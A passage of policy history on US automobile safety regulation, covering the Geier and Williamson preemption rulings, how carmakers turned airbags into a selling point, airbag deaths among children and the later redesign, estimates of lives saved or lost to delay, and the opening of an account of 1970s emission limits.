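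Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, objected to the majority's "unprecedented use of inferences from regulatory history and commentary". Neither the Act nor the rule expressly displaced suits like Geier's. He pointed out that the phase-in percentages were minimums, so a lawsuit that pushed companies to install airbags sooner would have served the rule's purpose of saving lives.

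Stevens's argument about the rule's effects was stronger than Breyer's. Dole wanted more airbags than the carmakers planned to install, and gave extra credit for them. In the mid-1980s, the threat to a mix of devices came from automatic belts, which most companies had chosen. But Breyer was right that the department had rejected a rule requiring airbags in every car and had given reasons for wanting several devices. A jury verdict that every 1987 car needed an airbag would have contradicted that decision.

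### What the ruling protected

The 1984 rule therefore helped carmakers in two ways. It let them use the cheaper device, and it protected them from lawsuits by people who said the companies should have used the better one. Companies, and often economists, like flexible rules, but this protection is a drawback that an agency can easily miss when writing one. Courts can still ask whether a careful company would have done more than a minimum standard requires, but under *Geier* they cannot ask this when the regulator deliberately sought a variety of devices.

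The Supreme Court limited this protection in 2011. Thanh Williamson had died in a 2002 crash while wearing only a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Two relatives wearing lap and shoulder belts survived. The family sued Mazda for not putting a shoulder belt in her seat. Federal rules allowed either kind of belt there, and the California courts, following *Geier*, dismissed the case.

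The Supreme Court revived the lawsuit. Breyer, again writing for the majority, said that this time the department had left the choice open mainly because it did not think requiring shoulder belts in those seats would be worth the cost. It had not wanted variety for its own sake, and it believed shoulder belts were safer and did not fear a public backlash. He reasoned that many safety rules involve such a judgment, and that if it were enough to block lawsuits, agencies could hardly set a minimum standard.

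The ABA Journal's *Tort Suits Citing Car Lap Belts Not Pre-empted by Federal Regs* reported that no justice dissented and that Elena Kagan did not take part. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to reject what she called an "overreading of *Geier*" by other courts, according to the National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases*. After *Williamson*, a company must show that its freedom to choose was an important aim of the federal rule, and the agency's explanation can decide the case.

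### Whether lawsuits brought airbags sooner

*Geier* came too late to affect how quickly airbags spread, because by 2000 every new car already had to have them. In the 1980s, the effect of such cases depended on whether carmakers expected to lose them.

In its 1999 brief supporting Honda in *Geier v. American Honda*, the Department of Justice argued that if carmakers had known in 1984 that they could be liable, the prospect of large damages would probably have led them to put airbags in all their cars. The department saw this as a reason to block the suits, since airbags in every car would have ended the variety of restraints Dole wanted. Geier's lawyers, oddly, had to play down the effect of liability. They said that it would not change what manufacturers did, and that if it did, more airbags would help the public accept them.

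The direct evidence that liability changed a company's plans comes mostly from Ford. Roger Maugh, its safety director, told Albaum that Ford had decided it needed to keep people restrained, or it was "forever going to be exposed to problems in litigation" and to a bad public image. Maugh said this years later, and Ford's marketing staff had also concluded that safety would help sell cars. Under the same strategy, Ford chose motorized belts as well as airbags, so at first the fear of lawsuits did not lead it to put an airbag in every car.

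Companies could also be sued over airbags that failed or went off by accident, which gave them a reason not to install them. Ford's insistence on insurance in 1977 reflected that worry. Lawsuits from people hurt in cars without airbags were a more distant and uncertain threat. Geier crashed five years after Honda built her car, and a federal appeals court in Boston had already ruled for General Motors in a similar case in 1988.

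Lawsuits probably strengthened the position of people inside Ford who already favored better restraints. But General Motors and Chrysler could expect the same kind of suits and still installed belts customers could unhook.

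## How Mercedes, Ford and Chrysler made airbags a selling point, 1983–1992

In May 1988, less than two years after the 1984 rule began to phase in, Chrysler promised to put a driver's airbag in every car it built in the United States by 1990. Nearly half of all new cars had a driver's airbag by the 1992 model year. Automatic belts had disappeared from new cars by 1995, although they cost much less and a company could still have used them to meet the rule during those years.

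### Mercedes and the "supplemental" airbag

Mercedes-Benz moved first, announcing in January 1983 a driver's airbag option on some of its 1984 models for $800 to $900. The courts were still reviewing the government's withdrawal of the passive restraint rule, so Mercedes could not know whether it would ever have to install airbags. Volvo had also publicized an airbag option, for its 1983 models, but never sold it.

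According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, Mercedes called its airbag a "supplemental restraint system", and other carmakers soon copied the name. For more than a decade, the industry and its critics had mostly debated belts and airbags as alternatives. The new name let a carmaker sell airbags and still insist that everyone buckle up.

Mercedes built its advertising around safety engineering. Abeles describes a 1984 television commercial that showed crash dummies hitting an airbag in slow motion, which taught viewers how the device worked. By the summer of 1984 it was selling every airbag it could supply. The airbag was standard on all Mercedes models sold in America by 1986, and by 1989 the company was reportedly making money on it.

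Mercedes had advantages few other carmakers shared. In the second half of the 1980s it sold only around 80,000 cars a year in the United States, to people who could afford an extra $800. But wealthy customers alone do not explain its success, because its airbags had sold poorly in Europe in the early 1980s.

### Ford's fleet cars and the $815 option

Ford's first customer was the federal government. Raymond Peck, who had withdrawn the passive restraint rule in 1981 as head of NHTSA, accepted that airbags worked but thought the law did not let him require a particular device. He urged carmakers to offer them and arranged for the government to buy about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, which NHTSA subsidized. Albaum thinks this kept a remnant of the airbag industry alive while carmakers planned to use belts in almost all their cars. Albaum supported the rule Peck had withdrawn, and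 so had little reason to flatter him.

Ford then offered the public a driver's airbag for $815 on the 1986 Tempo and its twin, the Mercury Topaz, which were among its cheapest cars. Donald Petersen, who ran the company, said that belts were still the best protection and that Ford wanted to "test customer acceptance of air bags in actual use".

By February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 cars in the test. Customers had to order them specially, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that dealers resisted requests for the option, much as General Motors dealers had in the 1970s. Petersen wrote to every Ford and Lincoln-Mercury dealer, tripled capacity to 36,000 cars a year and, in May 1987, temporarily cut the price to $295, although Ford said it had been losing money even at $815. Ford also sold the airbag in packages with other options, where it added only about $300. In the 1988 model year the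 company sold 13,471 cars with airbags, which was a large improvement but still a tiny part of its sales.

Ford's plans to install more airbags depended on a change in the rule. From the 1990 model year, every car would need automatic protection in both front seats, and Ford had not solved the problems with the passenger airbag, especially the danger to children sitting too close to it. Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, told NHTSA in 1986 that the company did not have enough engineers to solve them while also redesigning every model to meet the deadline. He said airbags would disappear unless a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt still complied with the rule.

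Helen Petrauskas, Maugh's superior, took over these talks from him. She took Ford's case to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose board, including Albaum, decided to support the company. Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow, two of the airbag's longest-standing advocates, did not, because they thought Ford could afford the engineering and was exaggerating the difficulty to protect its profits. Petrauskas told senators that with the extension, the number of cars Ford made each year with driver's airbags would be closer to a million than half a million. In March 1987, NHTSA granted the extension until September 1993.

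Ford roughly kept its word, selling about 770,000 such cars in 1990 and 879,000 in 1991. General Motors had talked of half a million by 1990 and nearly 3 million by 1992, if programs it was studying proved feasible. It sold about 417,000 in 1990 and a little over a million in 1992.

### Chrysler's promise

Lee Iacocca, Chrysler's chairman, announced that the company would make airbags standard equipment, which no American company had yet done. He had fought the airbag as president of Ford and repeated his objections in a best-selling autobiography. Chrysler joked about the reversal in full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month later, Ford said it would put airbags for both front seats in every 1989 Lincoln Continental and make airbags standard in 11 of its lines the following year.

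Chrysler's television campaign in 1990 went further than Mercedes's had. Iacocca sat opposite people who had survived bad crashes in Chryslers, including a Maryland woman who had hit a tree and said the airbag saved her life. In another commercial, a stuntman threw a crash dummy out of a car, took its place and drove into a barrier at 21 miles per hour. In March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop near Culpeper, Virginia, at a combined speed of about 70 miles per hour. Both drivers walked away, although one had not been wearing a belt, and Chrysler made a commercial about the crash.

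Chrysler sold about 509,000 more cars with airbags in 1990 than in 1989. At $500 per car, the figure Abeles assumes, the additional airbags cost the company about $250 million, in a year when its profit was $68 million. Chrysler raised its 1990 prices by an average of 5 percent and blamed much of the increase on the federal requirement.

That requirement explains much of Iacocca's change of mind. Albert Slechter, who handled Chrysler's relations with the federal government, said in 1988 that an optional airbag lost its meaning when every car had to have some kind of passive restraint. Chrysler would have to spend money on every car anyway, either on automatic belts, which few people wanted, or on airbags, which cost more but could be advertised. Slechter also expected large volumes to bring the price of airbags down. When Iacocca complained to Nixon in 1971, the rule he faced would have imposed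 much the same cost on every company and given Ford nothing its competitors lacked. In 1988 most of Chrysler's competitors were planning to use belts, so airbags would set its cars apart.

Invention & Technology says that Chrysler's decision caught Ford, General Motors and the main importers unprepared. Sales of cars with airbags, by model year, suggest that this was less true of Ford:

| Company | 1988 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
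|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler | 59,000 | 654,000 | 603,000 | 538,000 |
| Ford | 13,000 | 770,000 | 879,000 | 991,000 |
| General Motors | 3,000 | 417,000 | 918,000 | 1,051,000 |
| Toyota | 0 | 61,000 | 145,000 | 407,000 |

These figures come from Abeles. His figures for 1989 are unreliable because those for the three Detroit companies add up to more than the whole market. Ford sold more cars with airbags than Chrysler did in 1990, only two years after Chrysler's announcement. Ford had been asking NHTSA for leeway to introduce airbags since 1986, so it must have been well into its preparations when Chrysler made that announcement. Chrysler, the smallest of the three, made the boldest promise and got most of the publicity.

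General Motors was more reluctant. Its managers worried that buyers of cheaper models, such as the Pontiac Grand Am, would not accept the added price. In 1989 its president, Robert Stempel, warned that each airbag would cost more than $500. The company advertised its anti-lock brakes instead.

### How airbags replaced automatic belts

Abeles's figures for the whole American car market show how quickly the change came:

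| Model year | Cars with automatic belts | Cars with a driver's airbag | Share of sales with a driver's airbag | Cars with a passenger's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,570,000 | 107,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 1988 | 3,100,000 | 210,000 | 2% | 0 |
| 1989 | 3,900,000 | 630,000 | 6% | 0 |
| 1990 | 6,050,000 | 2,332,000 | 25% | 21,000 |
| 1991 | 5,100,000 | 3,016,000 | 37% | 72,000 |
| 1992 | 3,800,000 | 3,995,000 | 49% | 432,000 |
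| 1993 | 2,500,000 | 5,031,000 | 59% | 1,257,000 |
| 1994 | 950,000 | 7,239,000 | 81% | 5,008,000 |
| 1995 | 0 | 8,153,000 | 93% | 7,221,000 |

Japanese companies switched to airbags most abruptly. In the 1990 model year they had airbags in only 6 percent of the cars they sold in the United States, mostly luxury models, while American companies had them in a third of theirs. The Japanese had chosen automatic belts, so their prices rose by an average of only $205 that year, compared with $805 for the Detroit three. By the 1992 model year 54 percent of Japanese cars had airbags, slightly more than the 49.5 percent of American ones. The switch took only two years, even though companies that started late had to redesign their cars and compete for a limited supply of airbags.

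Iacocca had warned Nixon that safety rules would give Japanese carmakers a price advantage. In 1990 they had one because they had chosen the cheaper way to comply, but they soon gave up that advantage. They evidently thought they would lose more customers by not having airbags than by charging for them.

### Why buyers wanted them

News coverage was one of several things that made airbags easier to sell than they had been in 1974. Petrauskas believed that stories about people who had survived crashes did more for demand than any company's marketing. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered airbags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that this willingness grew as consumers heard about real crashes from the media and from friends. They estimated that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991, $393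 in 1992, $505 in 1993 and $512 in 1994.

These amounts help explain why Ford's optional airbag sold badly while standard airbags did well. NHTSA's contractors estimated that the Tempo's airbag should sell for $815 if Ford made 25,000 a year, and $258 if it made 350,000. Even after adjusting for inflation, the average buyer in 1991 would have refused the first price and accepted the second. So there was a market for airbags, but only if a company was willing to make hundreds of thousands of them before it knew how well they would sell. The rule reduced this risk, because the company had to equip all its cars with some kind of automatic restraint anyway.

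Average willingness to pay also hides large differences between people. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes. An option can sell well to such drivers even if most cars are sold without it. The researchers also found no significant effect of the two devices on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers used the added safety to travel faster, which would mean that buyers were paying partly for shorter trips.

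Surveys also suggest that interest in safety grew. In the 1980s, fewer than 10 percent of new car buyers named safety as the most important thing about a car, while from 1996 about a third of people did. But different firms ran the earlier and later polls, and there are no figures for the years between 1987 and 1996, when airbags spread. The surveys also can't show whether concern about safety sold airbags or years of airbag commercials made people think about safety. Abeles thinks both happened. In a national survey in late 1990, two-thirds of people had recently seen or heard an advertisement about airbags. Half of those people wanted a car with an airbag, though only 2 percent had one.

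The added cost does not appear to have driven customers away. Between 1989 and 2002, a model's sales rose by about 1,000 cars on average in the year it gained a standard airbag, even though its price rose faster than usual. Sales of the average model fell by about 2,300 a year. But General Motors, for one, prioritized new and redesigned models when it installed airbags, and a redesign can raise sales by itself.

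Insurers also offered buyers more money. Many had given discounts for automatic belts at least as large as those for a driver's airbag, though Nationwide was already favoring airbags in 1986. James Burnley, Elizabeth Dole's successor as Transportation Secretary, had challenged insurers to do more. In April 1988 USAA, a large car insurer, offered customers $300 for buying a car with an optional airbag, about what Ford charged for an airbag as part of a package. It also took 60 percent off their premiums for injury coverage and planned prizes, such as two-week cruises, for salespeople who sold airbags. State Farm announced discounts of 40 percent for cars with both airbags and automatic belts, 20 percent for a driver's airbag and 10 percent for automatic belts.

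The insurers offered these discounts before they had good evidence from claims. Later in 1988, both NHTSA and the insurers' own data institute reported that airbags had made no real difference to the cost of injury claims. Nobody knows how many cars the discounts helped sell. Allstate's 30 percent discount in the 1970s had done little to sell General Motors' airbags, so the money probably mattered less than the news coverage. Still, a bonus from an insurer may have persuaded some people that airbags worked.

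Published crash tests don't explain why demand for airbags took off around 1990, though Albaum says they made buyers more aware of safety, and names two programs. NHTSA had been crashing new cars and publishing the results since 1979, years before airbags caught on, and its ratings may have helped to prepare buyers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its own ratings in 1995, when nearly every new car already had an airbag.

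### What the rule did and what competition did

Sales figures can partly separate the effect of the rule from that of competition. In the 1990 model year, the share of cars that had to have passive restraints rose from 40 to 100 percent. Sales of cars with automatic belts rose by more than 2 million, and sales of cars with driver's airbags rose by 1.7 million. The deadline clearly caused most of this increase. Over the next three years the rule required nothing more of companies, yet the number of cars with driver's airbags more than doubled and the number with automatic belts fell by more than half. Competition for buyers is the best explanation for that shift. Congress passed an airbag mandate in December 1991, but its first deadline was almost five years away, and newspapers had reported that summer that carmakers were already planning to phase out automatic belts.

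The rule still shaped the competition. Most people preferred ordinary belts to automatic ones, but from 1990 a company could no longer sell a new car that had only ordinary belts in front. The extension Ford had won let companies keep ordinary belts if they added a driver's airbag, so some customers chose an airbag partly to avoid a motorized belt. In an unregulated market, airbags would have had to compete with ordinary belts that cost nothing extra and didn't annoy customers, as they had unsuccessfully in the 1970s.

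Regulation probably also explains the sudden spread of passenger airbags. Ford's extension ran out in September 1993, as the 1994 models arrived, and the number of cars with passenger airbags quadrupled that model year. The companies could have used automatic belts on the passenger side instead, but by then most of them evidently thought customers would object.

Mannering and Winston concluded that the market for airbags had generally worked efficiently, and they questioned the value of safety regulation. Albaum answers that they ignored the 1980s, when regulation sustained airbags with little help from the market. All the industry people Abeles interviewed put regulation first and consumer demand second. The two sides are partly describing different years. Mannering and Winston are persuasive about the early 1990s, when companies went well beyond the rule because doing so was profitable.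 But they don't explain how airbags became cheap and familiar enough for that to happen, and Albaum is more convincing on this point.

Airbags spread in Europe without a legal requirement, but later than in the United States. Most drivers in Germany, Britain and Scandinavia already wore belts, so protecting people who did not had little appeal. Interest grew around 1990 and 1991, when car magazines reported the American experience with airbags and one German magazine published crash tests of Mercedes cars with and without them. In Britain, Mercedes cut the price of its airbag option from £1,433 to £750 in 1991, around the time BMW and Volvo began offering theirs for £745 and £730. By 1995 observers expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have a driver's airbag, compared with 93 percent in the United States. European factories made 7.8 million airbags that year and 24.8 million in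 2000.

This is good evidence that people will buy airbags without a law. It is weaker evidence that airbags would have succeeded if no country had required passive restraints, because European buyers learned from American crashes, and carmakers and suppliers had already learned to mass-produce airbags for the American market.

Anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, are a better test because no American rule required them. They cost more than airbags. By 2001, nearly all European cars sold in the United States had anti-lock brakes, but fewer than 70 percent of the Detroit companies' cars did, and only about half of the Japanese companies'. General Motors had installed them in 80 to 90 percent of its cars since 1994, but it stopped making them standard on most models for 2003 to save about $160 a car. At the same time, it dropped standard side airbags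 from most models to save another $60.

Side airbags later spread in a similar way. Volvo introduced them on an expensive 1995 model, and other companies usually put them in their luxury cars one to three years before their ordinary ones. No rule required them, though federal side-impact tests were getting stricter. In both cases, competition got a costly safety device into a large share of cars, starting with the most expensive models. But without a rule, not every car got the device, and a company could drop it when it needed to cut costs.

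The competition over airbags was also among established carmakers, and no newcomer to the market forced them to offer airbags. Mercedes was protecting a reputation for engineering. Ford had worked on airbags since the 1950s, and Chrysler wanted to stand out from its two larger Detroit rivals. The Japanese companies, which had entered the American market much later and were still winning customers from Detroit, mostly waited until the others had shown that airbags would sell.

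## The 1991 mandate and the people airbags killed

Congress finally required airbags by name in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a large highway and transit law that President George H. W. Bush signed on December 18, 1991. The requirement drew little debate. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada and three colleagues had proposed it because they thought airbags were clearly better than automatic belts, especially detachable ones.

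The law required NHTSA to rewrite Standard 208 on a fixed schedule. In the 1997 model year, 95 percent of new cars had to have airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, and every new car had to have them after that. Light trucks, which include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, needed a driver's airbag in 80 percent of 1998 models and airbags for both front seats in all 1999 models. Each of these seats also needed an ordinary lap and shoulder belt, so carmakers could no longer comply with automatic belts.

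The companies had little reason to fight. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA's rulemaking, reports that they were already planning airbags for both front seats in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. The carmakers' trade association's only objection was that the law named a device instead of setting a performance standard, though it also asked for more time, which Congress granted. Jerry Curry, the head of NHTSA, complained of "micromanagement legislation", but the administration did not oppose the law. Insurers, who had fought for passive restraints in the Supreme Court, took no position.

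At the start of the 1990s, almost everything people knew about how airbags performed on the road came from drivers' airbags. Only 1 or 2 percent of new cars had an airbag for the front passenger seat, where many parents put their children.

### How an airbag could kill in a minor crash

The unbelted dummy in Standard 208's 30-mile-an-hour crash test was the size of an average man. With no belt to help, the bag had to come out very fast and with enough force to stop a man that size by itself. In most cars the bag had a single level of force, and it went off in crashes at speeds as low as about 10 miles an hour. It came out just as hard at 10 miles an hour as at 30, although the slower crash has only one-ninth the energy, because energy rises with the square of the speed.

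An inflating airbag was usually harmless to someone sitting well back, who met the bag once it had filled. Experts advised staying at least ten inches away. A person closer than that could be hit by the bag while it was still bursting out of its cover. Unbelted children often ended up that close because they slid forward against the dashboard when the driver braked before the crash. A rear-facing infant seat put a baby's head next to the airbag from the start, and short drivers tended to sit close to the wheel.

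Airbags killed 231 people in the United States from 1990 to 2003: 119 children, 23 infants, 79 drivers and 10 adult passengers. Albaum gives nearly the same numbers of driver and adult passenger deaths as of the start of 2004. He lists only 41 children, but this is probably a misprint for 141, since NHTSA had confirmed 92 child deaths by May 2000.

NHTSA's investigations show who was most at risk. By June 1998 it had recorded 40 drivers killed by airbags, 30 of them women and 22 apparently not wearing belts. Of the 48 children killed, 40 were apparently unrestrained. Ten of the 13 infants killed were in rear-facing seats, and two were on an adult's lap. The death of a one-year-old girl in Idaho, whom an airbag decapitated in a minor collision, drew wide attention. "Is this regulation killing children? Yes," Senator Dirk Kempthorne of Idaho told a hearing in 1997.

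Experience in Europe supports the view that the test with an unbelted dummy was a large part of the problem. Many European driver's airbags were 30 to 50 percent smaller than American ones because their designers could assume that people wore belts. Reviews of European crashes did not find the serious injuries that American airbags had caused, although the samples were small.

### What carmakers had warned of

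Carmakers had known about the danger to children since General Motors' tests in 1969. They raised it repeatedly, but according to Albaum they withdrew the objection more than once, saying there were solutions. Ford raised it again in 1986, when it asked for more time to develop passenger airbags.

In 1992 the companies' trade association asked NHTSA to require a label warning that an airbag "could impart serious or even fatal injury" to someone close to the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety opposed the request, partly because sitting close to the wheel was dangerous in any crash, and partly because it thought the association had not shown that a warning was needed. As late as October 1993 the institute wrote in its newsletter that airbag injuries were a reason for "Concern, Not Alarm". By then it knew of five or six drivers and two children killed by airbags.

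The companies' own conduct weakens their claim to have been right all along. When Ford's extension ran out in 1993, no manufacturer cited the danger to children as a reason to hold back passenger airbags, which were selling well. NHTSA later pointed out that the standard had always allowed gentler or more adaptable designs. General Motors' optional 1974 airbags had such a design. But the agency had never required companies to test with a dummy the size of a child or a small woman. It also knew about the risk, and in December 1991, the month Bush signed the law, it advised parents not to put rear-facing infant seats in front of an airbag.

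### Labels, weaker bags and the 2000 rule

In the fall of 1996, two studies showed that passenger airbags were harming children. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the airbags cut deaths among front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 18 percent, but that deaths among children under ten were 33 percent higher than expected. NHTSA put the increase at 13.5 percent for children under 13, a figure it included in its report but not in its press release.

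Ricardo Martinez, an emergency physician who had run NHTSA since 1994, began with the quickest remedy, getting children into the back seat. Carmakers, airbag suppliers, insurers and safety groups pledged $10 million for a public campaign, and the agency ordered more prominent warning labels. According to the National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026), an account that relies heavily on Martinez, officials first proposed wording about unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats because they feared a blunter message would turn people against airbags. Parents whose children had died wanted the blunter message, and the final label read, "Children can be killed or seriously injured by the airbag."

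In March 1997 NHTSA let companies weaken their airbags, and the companies expected to do so by 20 to 35 percent. Instead of crashing a car with unbelted dummies into a barrier, a company could put the dummies on a sled that slowed down more gradually, so a weaker bag could pass. The agency feared that weaker bags would fail to save some unbelted adults, possibly more people than the change would save. Martinez later said that "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". He also worried that if airbags kept killing children, the public would stop accepting them.

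From 1998, people who could not avoid the danger, such as parents with no room for a child in the back and drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the wheel, could apply for a switch to turn an airbag off. NHTSA made applicants fill out forms and checked every request because it expected that people would forget to turn the airbag back on. By October 1999 it had approved about 57,000 requests but knew of only 11,195 installed switches. Some dealers refused to install them for fear of lawsuits.

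In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require more advanced airbags, and the agency issued the rule in May 2000. The rule added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. For each child dummy, a carmaker could show either that the airbag would not go off or that it would inflate gently enough not to injure the child. The requirement applied to a growing share of new vehicles from the 2004 model year and to all of them by 2007.

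The hardest question was how fast to crash the unbelted dummies. Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and a group of bereaved parents wanted to go back to 30 miles an hour, arguing that better technology could protect both unbelted adults and children. Carmakers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted 25. A crash at 30 has 44 percent more energy, and they feared that testing at that speed would bring back more powerful bags. NHTSA reluctantly chose 25.

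Airbag deaths peaked at 53 in 1997, then fell to 24 in 1999 and 6 in 2002, before the 2000 rule applied to any cars. More people were wearing belts and putting children in the back, which must have helped. But most American cars got weaker bags in 1998, and after that year a disproportionate share of the deaths happened in older models. This suggests the redesign also helped, since parents' new habits should have made older cars safer too.

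NHTSA's fear about unbelted adults was apparently unfounded. In 2003 a panel of carmakers, officials and safety groups heard that airbags had become slightly more effective, if anything, since companies weakened them. If the test had allowed it, the companies could probably have weakened airbags years earlier with little loss of life among adults.

### How many lives airbags saved

NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 42,856 lives in the United States through 2012. By the start of 2004, airbags had killed about 231 people and, by the agency's estimate, saved 13,967, or about 60 for each person killed.

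In the early years, airbags saved far fewer people for each person they killed, especially on the passenger side. In early 1997, NHTSA credited airbags with saving 1,639 drivers and 189 passengers, and counted 52 people killed by them, including 32 infants and children. At that point passenger airbags had killed roughly one child for every six people they saved. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, told federal safety investigators that year that the passenger airbag was "not acceptable" as it stood, but that moving children to the back seat would improve matters.

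Airbags also proved less effective than the government had promised. NHTSA's forecast when it issued the 1984 rule can be compared with the results it published in 2001, which came from actual crashes:

| Protection | Forecast reduction in deaths, 1984 | Measured reduction in driver deaths, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag alone | 20–40% | 14% |
| Airbag with lap and shoulder belt | 45–55% | 51% |

These figures cover every kind of crash, which is why 14 percent is so much lower than NHTSA's 34 percent for frontal crashes.

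The forecast was therefore accurate for people who wore seat belts, who got most of their protection from the belt, but much too optimistic for the unbelted people airbags were supposed to protect. General Motors' engineers had come closer in 1973 with their much-criticized estimate of 18 percent.

### Which objections proved right

Carmakers were right that airbags endangered children and that belts mattered more. The safety advocates and insurers who had once presented airbags as a substitute for belts later agreed that people needed both. But in 1996 the president of the carmakers' association called passive protection "an illusion". That was an exaggeration, because even a 14 percent reduction in deaths among unbelted drivers saves many lives.

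Carmakers were wrong about most of the commercial risks. Abeles found that airbags became much cheaper when made in large volumes and had little effect on car sales. The lawsuits carmakers had feared since the 1970s mostly failed. By August 1996, Chrysler had not lost a jury award in about 200 cases over allegedly faulty airbags, and General Motors had won 11 of its 12 jury verdicts. Airbags were also more reliable than critics had predicted. A *Detroit Free Press* investigation in 1992 concluded that they triggered properly more than 99 percent of the time.

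Most people still wanted airbags, although William Coleman had feared in 1976 that the public would reject them. In a Gallup poll in October 1996, 83 percent of respondents had heard reports about airbags and small children, and 77 percent thought a passenger airbag made the front seat more dangerous for a child. Even so, 65 percent wanted their next vehicle to have airbags on both sides, and only 18 percent wanted none.

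The companies' correct objections were mostly reasons to design airbags differently and encourage belt use, and weaker reasons to have no airbags at all. A company that believed a powerful bag would kill children could have asked for a gentler test in the 1970s and offered to install airbags that passed it.

### What the delay cost

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how many people died because airbags arrived late. In 1984 NHTSA calculated that airbags in every car would save between 4,410 and 8,960 lives a year, assuming that an airbag alone prevented 20 to 40 percent of deaths. Scaling either end of that range down to the measured 14 percent gives about 3,100 lives a year (4,410 × 14/20, or 8,960 × 14/40).

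That result assumes that only about one person in eight wears a belt. Belt use rose from 14 percent in 1983 to 71 percent in 2000, and an airbag adds less protection for people who buckle up. With belt use of 40 percent, roughly the middle of that range, NHTSA's effectiveness figures for frontal crashes imply that airbags would save 2,500 lives a year, about a fifth fewer.

A car built without an airbag usually goes without one until the owner scraps it. Over its life on the road, a whole model year of such cars therefore costs about as many lives as a fully equipped fleet would save in one year. The total depends on when airbags could have become standard:

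- **From the 1976 models:** This was the August 1975 deadline, which most carmakers had once said they could meet. Adding up the share of cars sold without a driver's airbag from then until 1995 gives the equivalent of 16.5 full model years, or about 41,000 deaths.
- **From the 1984 models:** By then Brock Adams's rule would have covered every car, though it also allowed automatic belts. The same sum gives 8.5 model years, or about 21,000 deaths.

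These estimates could be too high for several reasons. They assume that early airbags would have worked as well as those of the 1990s. Automatic belts saved some people in the cars that had them. Early airbags would also have killed children, perhaps more than airbags did in the 1990s, because no state required child seats until 1978. And if airbags had been settled law by 1984, carmakers would have had no escape clause to give them a reason to pay for a campaign for state belt laws, which saved many lives quickly. The estimates could also be too low, because they treat passenger airbags as if they had spread as fast as driver's airbags, and leave out light trucks.

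Mashaw and Harfst say the delay led to thousands of deaths. Even if the estimate from the 1984 models is twice the true number, around 10,000 people died. Carmakers were not responsible for all of the delay. The government's poorly specified crash dummy held up airbags in 1972, and the ignition interlock, Coleman's decision and the 1981 rescission also delayed them.

### A regulator that follows the industry

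In 1991 Congress required airbags, which carmakers had already decided to install. Mashaw and Harfst argue that most of NHTSA's important rules since about 2002 have been like this. In its early years the agency tried to force companies to develop new technology, and it lost six of the ten court challenges to its rules between 1968 and 1978. It then turned mainly to recalls of defective cars. When Congress pushed it to write rules again, the agency mostly required equipment that was already spreading.

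The 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is an example. Carmakers had the system in 29 percent of their 2006 models and planned to have it in 71 percent by 2011. NHTSA required it in all light vehicles by the 2012 model year, and 98 percent of existing systems already met its technical standard. The agency credited the rule with saving at least 1,547 lives a year, but that estimate assumed companies would have stopped at 71 percent. Based on the trend, Mashaw and Harfst think nearly every car would have had the system by 2015 anyway.

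Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes that NHTSA retreated from making rules, noting that it kept issuing a substantial number of them. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules does not show how much those rules require. The evidence supports Mashaw and Harfst, at least on stability control.

This approach has advantages. Companies rarely sue over a rule that requires what they already sell, and years of use give a device's faults time to show up. If Congress had waited for more experience with passenger airbags, it might have learned about the danger to children before it set a deadline. But the companies were about to install those airbags anyway, so waiting would not have kept them off the road.

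An agency that waits for carmakers to move first delays the spread of a technology and sometimes loses it altogether. Without the prospect of a requirement, airbag development might have ended in the early 1980s, leaving such an agency with no airbags to extend to more cars.

The problem is worse when a device mainly protects people other than the buyer. Drivers looking at their phones cause a good deal of harm to others, and Mashaw and Harfst point out that inventors have developed devices that disable a driver's phone while the car is moving. Few drivers want these devices, so carmakers have little reason to install them. NHTSA has issued only voluntary guidelines on distraction, partly, Mashaw and Harfst believe, because of how drivers reacted to the ignition interlock.

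## Honda's low-emission engine and the claim that a standard could not be met

Car exhaust is an external harm, one that falls on people other than the product's buyer and seller. Someone who buys a cleaner car gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air, so carmakers could not expect low emissions to attract buyers as airbags later did. Yet they cut emissions sharply in their 1975 models, fifteen years before every new car had to have a passive restraint. During the fight over emission limits, Honda, a motorcycle company that had only recently begun selling cars in America, built an engine that met limits the Detroit companies said they could not meet in time.

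### A 90 percent cut by 1975

Until 1970, federal law tied emission limits to what existing technology could achieve, and the technology improved slowly. Judge Harold Leventhal recalled in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. The carmakers settled.

On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, setting emission cuts and deadlines for cars in the law itself. Starting with the 1975 models, cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned that the amendments could do "irreparable damage to the American economy", according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso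 (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

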